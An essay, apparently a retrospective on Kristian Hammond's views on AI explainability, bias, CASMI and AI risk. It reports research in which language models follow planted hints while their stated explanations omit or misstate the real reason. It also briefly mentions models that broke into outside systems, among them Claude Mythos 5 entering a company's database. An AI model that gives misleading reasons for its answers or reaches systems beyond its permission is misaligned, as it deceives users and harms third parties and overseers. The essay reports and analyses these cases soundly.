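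Hammond gave several examples of how bad people are at making decisions. One is anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against whatever number we saw last. His son's request for a bigger allowance would seem small while Hammond was reading about a $1.4 billion takeover, but much larger if he had just looked at the price of gas. Another is assuming that things will stay as they are, which nearly killed him when he resisted the idea that he had a pulmonary embolism until he could hardly breathe. He argued that machines don't have these biases and can help us with ours. An investor may hold on to a bad stock out of embarrassment, and a machine could ask, "If you didn't already own it, would you buy now?"

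Hammond didn't want to hand decisions over to algorithms, because people know things about the world that machines don't. But he ended by approving of the calculations that already inform decisions about proportionality, because their output gives people an "anchor". This is odd, since his first example of faulty thinking had been anchoring, which pulls people towards a number whether or not it is right.

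By December he was writing about the biases of machines. His TechCrunch piece, *5 Unexpected Sources of Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, names five, which The Good Men Project summarises:

- **Data-driven bias.** A system that learns from a skewed set of examples will be skewed too, however many examples there are.
- **Bias through interaction.** A system that learns from its users can pick up their prejudices.
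- **Emergent bias.** Personalised services such as Facebook end up shielding people from information that conflicts with their beliefs.
- **Similarity bias.** A system that selects stories resembling each other gives readers a set that all agree.
- **Conflicting goals bias.** A system that earns clicks may show people job descriptions that fit stereotypes, even if other jobs would suit them better.

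In *What can we do about bias in AI?*, Morgan illustrates the first with HP cameras that failed to track non-white faces, and the second with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users got to post racist messages within a day. The case of conflicting goals is a mild version of the problem Russell described, in which a system pursues an objective that omits something people care about.

The two pieces can both be right. A program feels no embarrassment about a bad investment, but it can still learn from skewed data. The April argument works best, though, for software that calculates from numbers, like the imaginary stock adviser. A system that learns from loan officers' past decisions will also learn whatever biases shaped them.

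Language models now show bias in the area where Hammond most wanted explanations. *MortarBench* (2026), which tested them on mortgage applications, added deposits under different names to bank statements and asked which might be foreign. On average, the models flagged non-English company names about 65 percentage points more often than English ones. Some gap is reasonable for companies, since a company's name can be a clue to where it is based. A gap is harder to defend for people's names, where the bias was also extreme.

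### What an explanation costs

A year after Hammond's transparency column, David Weinberger of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued against the demand for explanations in a Wired op-ed, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* (Berkman Klein Center, 2018). Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* gives his reasoning. People who build a model limit it to as many variables as they can understand. A machine-learning system can accurately predict an illness, for instance, from relationships too complex to simplify that far, and forcing it to be understandable removes the complexity that made it useful. Weinberger suggested governing what systems are optimised for. Society would decide how much speed driverless cars should give up for safety, then look at the overall results without having to understand each decision.

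This is a serious problem for Hammond's middle level, where a system must pick out the features that mattered. If a thousand features each moved a score slightly, any short list will mislead. But overall results are little use to someone who has been refused a mortgage. She may know that the bank's system is right 95 percent of the time and still not know whether her refusal was one of the mistakes.

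Weinberger's op-ed *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023) is also milder than its title. He supports efforts to make machine learning easier to interpret and considers them a potentially powerful weapon against bias. He also points out that people can detect some biases without seeing inside the model, by changing an input and watching what happens. *MortarBench* found its bias this way, and the method is close to asking "What about X?"

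For some decisions, using a model that people can understand may not reduce accuracy. Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, interviews Cynthia Rudin, a specialist in such models. Rudin once tried to find weak points in New York's power grid with a black box, which recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above the black box's. She says that simple models also do as well as complicated ones on many noisy problems, including loan decisions, and that she and her collaborators have proved this under quite general conditions. The noise makes it hard to tell statistically whether a complicated model is any better. If she is right, Hammond's mortgage rule sacrifices little or no accuracy, and Weinberger's objection applies mainly to areas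 like images and language.

Rudin's work also complicates what an explanation means, because many different models often fit the same data equally well. Suppose a bank has two equally accurate models, one relying heavily on savings and the other on time in a job. An applicant with good savings and a new job might pass the first and fail the second. "You haven't been in your job long enough" would correctly explain why the second model rejected her, but it wouldn't show that she was a bad risk.

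### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Hammond worried about systems that provided no reasons for their answers. Language models can generate reasons for almost anything, but those reasons may not be faithful descriptions of what produced the answer.

Researchers often test this by planting a misleading hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, they check whether it acknowledges the hint's influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models whose weights are public. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model acknowledged it in 39.7 percent of cases and the best in 89.9 percent.

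*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) then compared the models' working with the answers users see. In 55.4 percent of 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint, the working mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. In another 11.8 percent, neither mentioned it. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most faithful model in the first study, mentioned the hint in its working but not in its answer 92.5 percent of the time. In Hammond's terms, such a model has a fairly good audit trail but a poor explanation for the user. The comparison relied on keywords, though, and a short answer can leave something out without being deceptive.

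Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, were more encouraging. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict correctly 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 percent. Scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about itself that outsiders lack.

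But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the men die, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again killing the men. Its real principle was probably to spare the women, so anyone who judged it by the stated one would have been misled.

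In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tried something very like Hammond's "What about X?" Rastogi asked small open models to choose among several options and say what was missing from one they had rejected. About 32 percent of their specific complaints were false, because the text contained the supposedly missing fact. When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one set of models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not replicate in a second set.

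It isn't clear that better models will fix this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) associates each doubling of model size with a 12-point rise in faithfulness, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the leading companies' models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models trained to reason step by step described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than other models.

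If Hammond's April 2016 piece is right, a human loan officer's stated reasons may not be the real ones either. But a bank can test a machine in a way it can't test a loan officer, by running the same application through it a thousand times and changing one detail each time. The "consider" half of Hammond's best level therefore looks more valuable than the "explain" half, because it lets users test a system without relying on its explanations.

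### The adoption forecast

Hammond ended the 2017 column by predicting that people would not fully trust AI without transparency, and that its adoption would stall without trust. This prediction was wrong about AI in general. More than a billion people now use AI, and the most popular systems are far more opaque than the ones he was writing about. He had complained that vendors thought good performance should be enough to win acceptance, but it was enough for most users.

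Hammond could say that much of this use is closer to photo tagging than to mortgages, and that chatbots at least appear to explain themselves. He could also say that people still don't fully trust AI, but that would mean they are using it without the trust he thought adoption needed.

The forecast is more plausible for banks and other large organisations, where someone has to answer for a decision. Hall (2026), in *Why transparent AI matters for enterprise trust*, still warns that black boxes could slow adoption. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, interview two Barclays analysts whose method for monitoring AI examines a model's internal workings instead of relying on the model's own account. This is evidence that a bank wants explanations, but not that it will refuse to use AI without them.

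Hammond expected customers to refuse to use opaque systems, which would have forced companies to make their systems transparent to sell them. Most customers didn't refuse, so where explanations matter, somebody has to require them. American law, for example, requires lenders to give reasons to people they turn down for credit.

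## What carried over to his work on AI safety, and what changed

According to Morris, Salesforce bought Narrative Science in 2021. The next year, Hammond launched the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) at Northwestern with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of Underwriters Laboratories, which is best known for testing the safety of electrical products. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Making AI Safety a Priority*, Underwriters Laboratories committed $7 million over three years, and the two institutions had been mapping the effects of machine learning on health and safety since 2020. Hammond wanted to "go beyond platitudes" and work out what safety means for systems in use.

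### How CASMI works

Hammond told Morris that before anyone can prevent harm, "we have to understand and articulate what issues exist." CASMI turns this into a two-phase evaluation. The first phase is only for collecting facts about a system: where its data came from, how it applies its algorithms, and how its designers meant people to interact with it. The second is for assessing how a system like that affects the goals and values of the field that uses it.

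One example is the software that turns doctors' consultations into notes, which Hammond criticised in December 2024. The facts would include whose voices it was trained on, how it guesses at unclear words, and whether doctors can check the text against a recording. Whether the guessing is acceptable depends on the field, because an invented word in a podcast transcript is a nuisance, but an invented drug in a patient's record could kill someone.

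CASMI therefore has no single definition of safety. It describes its aim as machine intelligence that is "safe, equitable, and beneficial", and at its workshop in January 2023 researchers were still discussing how to define and measure safety. Its method resembles product testing, which suits the sponsor but works less well for a system that harms people who never used it. When Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's database, the company wasn't a user and nobody had designed the interaction. An evaluator could fit that case into the second phase, but would be unlikely to find it by asking how the system interacts with its users.

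The first five project leaders came from New York University, MIT, the University of Wisconsin, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Cal Poly, according to Northwestern Engineering's *CASMI Celebrates Launch with Ribbon Cutting, Panel Discussion* (2022). In February 2023 CASMI announced $2.2 million for eight more projects, or about $275,000 each. Much of the research concerns specific groups of people or specific uses of AI. One team tracked the eye movements of 11 people with disabilities and concluded that designers could probably make assistive devices smoother to control. Another was building a tutoring system for Latina breast cancer survivors who have trouble reading. Others developed stress tests for safety-critical systems and a scorecard for a system's effect on human well-being. By 2025, Hammond told Morris, CASMI was funding a dozen projects on the effects of AI on mental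 health, children, law, medicine and journalism.

Part of this work supports the AI Incident Database, an open-source record of AI failures that is older than CASMI. Anyone can report a harm or a near miss, and in March 2023 the database held more than 2,400 reports of over 400 incidents. These reports are good evidence of what kinds of things go wrong, but they can't show how often, because nobody counts the uses that went well and harms that nobody notices go unreported.

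It is hard to tell how active CASMI is now. Its original funding would have run out around the start of 2025 unless the sponsor renewed it. Northwestern Engineering still had a page for it, *Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence*, in July 2026, but CASMI's own news page had nothing after December 2024.

### Ideas that carried over

Hammond's idea of the machine as a partner changed least. In Northwestern Engineering's *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?*, an interview from November 2024, he compared AI to "another smart person in the room", who should join the conversation without dominating it. A year later he told Morris that machines should be "partners that make us smarter". He compared this to his own job, which is to teach students how to break down a problem rather than to answer their questions. He wants systems to offer several perspectives on contested questions,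 which would help with the one-sided feeds he had described in 2016. In 2024 he still worried that people's news feeds differ so much that common ground is getting harder to find.

He also kept calling for transparency, but by 2023 he was asking it of companies. In 10News' *Experts US needs to take steps to regulate rapidly evolving AI*, he complained that AI companies won't reveal how they train their systems or how they decide what users shouldn't see. In 2017 he had asked for systems that could explain a particular decision. A company could publish everything about its training without meeting that earlier demand, because its model might still be unable to explain why it refused an applicant a mortgage.

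Hammond has continued to dismiss the idea of killer machines. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by industry leaders and researchers, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hammond called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "shockingly overly dramatic". That October, CBS News quoted him as calling most scenarios of AI domination "quite stupid". In WTTW News' *Tech Leaders, Policy Makers Weigh Both Risks and Potential*, he said people should deal with bias, prejudice and addictive systems instead.

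His reason had changed, though. In 2014 he argued that designers could give machines harmless goals, and in 2023 he argued that talk of extinction distracted people from existing harms. The new argument is weaker because Hammond had published a list of AI's biases in 2016, so governments had years to act on them before the extinction statement appeared.

He has said less about superintelligence. In July 2024 he commented on OpenAI's five-step plan for general AI, under the headline "Vision or Mirage?" But he doesn't appear to have said since 2022 whether he still expects machines to match people in his lifetime, or whether he still thinks designers can simply choose a machine's goals. We can only infer from his tone that he still holds these views. He also doesn't appear to have commented on the models that broke into outside computer systems in 2026.

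Those break-ins make it harder to separate present harms from rogue machines. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said in a discussion published by AIhub (2026) that recent models should count as rogue AI "in some sense". He compared them to a program that damages your files before you can stop it. Such behaviour is very different from that of the machines in the film *The Terminator*, but it is a present harm, and by CASMI's own method it deserves study.

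Hammond's general attitude is still common among Chicago-area academics. In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), Dan Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern, said most experts think general AI that could threaten humanity is "many breakthroughs away". Hank Hoffmann, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, also thought the "cinematic version" of the threat was overblown. But he saw some benefit in a slowdown, because AI is producing software faster than people can verify it.

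### From "absurdist" to "today"

Hammond's remarks on regulation look like a reversal. In 2014 he called regulating AI "absurdist". In June 2023 he said of systems that are biased or addictive, or that cause depression, "We need regulations over those and we need them today." He went further than Linna, who questioned whether broad new rules were needed when existing laws already addressed some of the issues.

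The two remarks are compatible, because in 2014 Hammond objected to rules for machines that nobody had built, and in 2023 he asked for rules for products that millions of people used. Founding CASMI, a safety centre, fits with both, since it does research and doesn't write laws. The centre is also roughly what Russell asked for in 2014, except that Russell wanted the research to cover machines that didn't exist yet.

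In 2023, Hammond complained that "no one's moving" on harms that "we understand really well". That inaction counts against his earlier advice to wait. If governments are this slow to act on harms that everyone can see, they should start discussing constraints on more capable machines well before those machines arrive.

### Bias and weaker thinking

A designer could use Hammond's 2016 list of five sources of bias as a checklist of things to fix. In 2025 he told Morris that "it's impossible to build a system without bias", and that understanding how people will use the system matters more.

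He is right in at least one sense. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and that 50 in the first group would default but only 20 in the second. The bank's model treats the groups alike by two reasonable standards. It catches 80 percent of the defaulters in each group, and 80 percent of the people it rejects in each group would have defaulted. It rejects 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. Since the first group has 50 reliable payers and the second has 80, the model wrongly rejects 20 percent of reliable payers in the first group and 5 percent in the second. As long as the model catches some defaulters and wrongly rejects some reliable payers, the bank can't equalise those rates without giving up one of the two standards.

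Somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept, and, as Hammond says, the choice depends on what the system is for. But some bias can be avoided. CASMI's researchers found in 2023 that a common technique for improving accuracy was more likely to worsen fairness for historically disadvantaged groups, and designers can choose not to use it.

In 2014 Hammond expected machines to take over dull mental work and free people for more interesting thinking. The bigger change is that he now worries people who use AI will stop thinking. "I desperately want intelligent systems," he told Morris, but taking away our ability to reason would be "horrible for humanity."

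He used predictive text to explain how this might happen. Your phone suggests the most likely reply, you accept it, and it works. Accepting soon becomes a habit, and in time you make fewer decisions about what to say. Hammond didn't think this was a crisis in itself, but he expected people's communication to become more standardised and their view of the world to narrow.

The machines have changed too, since chatbots will also do the analysis that Quill left to people. Even Quill may have had a hidden drawback, if writing dull reports was how junior analysts learned to find what was interesting in the data.

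Hammond has only partly reversed his earlier position. In early 2023 he called ChatGPT an "exceptionally great tool for education" and argued that it could improve students' critical thinking. The stock adviser he imagined in 2016, which asks an investor whether she would buy the stock today, is the kind of machine he wants now, because it makes her think. But he has more faith in human reasoning than he did. In 2016 he stressed how badly people make decisions and thought machines could correct them. In his 2025 story about the false eclipse, he corrected the machine because he realised that a real eclipse would have been on the news.

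Hammond supports this fear of losing skills with examples rather than measurements, and people once had similar fears about calculators. Losing a skill matters little if a machine is reliably better at it, but it matters a lot if you need the skill to notice when the machine is wrong. The AI Incident Database is unlikely to settle the question, because a gradual loss of skill has no date and no obvious victim.

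### "They aren't reasoning"

In *Why this company will help change the future of artificial intelligence*, his 2017 column on David Ferrucci's company Elemental Cognition, Hammond divided thinking into fast and slow. Machines could do the fast part, such as recognising what is in an image or flagging a transaction as fraudulent, but people still had to do the slow part of working out what to do about it. Companies kept asking him how to fit the fast part into the slow, and he feared they would lose interest in AI if nobody could tell them.

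Hammond trusted Ferrucci to close the gap because Ferrucci was "less a scientist and more an engineer". Hammond guessed that the new system would draw inferences from what machine learning recognised.

Eight years later, Hammond told Morris that chatbots still weren't reasoning. He had seemed less sure in October 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step. According to the headline CASMI gave his comment that month, the project "Bridges the Gap Between Conversation and Reasoning". In July 2024, though, he had told The New York Times that chatbots have difficulty with maths "because they were never designed to do it."

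They were good at it by late 2026. On 23 November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities that look almost identical. For a square of four numbers, with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. As the square gets bigger, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of the square's size. The models proved that no method of computing the permanent can keep the number of operations to polynomial growth.

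Hammond said chatbots make mistakes because they look for the most likely answer instead of the right one. This explanation fits the false eclipse but not the proofs, because nobody had written a correct proof for the models to repeat. Both companies also produced versions of the proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. In the November 2024 interview Hammond was still using his behavioural definition of AI, and we would certainly say that a human who proved VP ≠ VNP had been reasoning.

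He could reply that he meant the chatbots of 2025, although o1 was already a year old. His remark is still a useful warning about quick answers from a search engine, because a model that can prove theorems may answer a question about an eclipse incorrectly.

The 2017 column looks better than the 2025 remark. The reasoning came from language models, not Elemental Cognition, but pairing such a model with Lean, which works by strict logical rules, is close to the combination Hammond hoped for.

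### The gorilla problem

If machines can reason, it is less obvious why they should remain partners. Ayse Guvencer, a Northwestern graduate living in Dublin, raised this in a response to Morris's profile. She was proud of Hammond's work, but wrote that in the rush to general AI, "replacement seems to be the vision." She mentioned a 13 percent drop in the workforce for recent graduates. The figure probably comes from a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, which makes a much narrower claim. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found a relative fall in employment of that size among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

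Her objection doesn't depend on the number. Hammond was describing what developers should build, but an employer who can replace an analyst has little reason to pay for a machine that makes the analyst smarter.

Guvencer also raised what Russell calls the "gorilla problem". The survival of gorillas depends on a more intelligent species, and they have no say in what it does. People can destroy gorillas without hating them, just by clearing their forests for farmland. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, asked how people can "maintain power, forever" over entities that will eventually become more powerful than they are.

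Gorillas didn't design us, and this weakness in the comparison favours Hammond. But designing a machine helps only while its designers can tell what they have built and correct it. Guvencer thought this was already getting difficult and would get harder once AI does the AI research, so she wanted an international agreement like the nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Hammond wants the machine to join the conversation without dominating it, but people may not get to decide that if the machine is much cleverer than they are.
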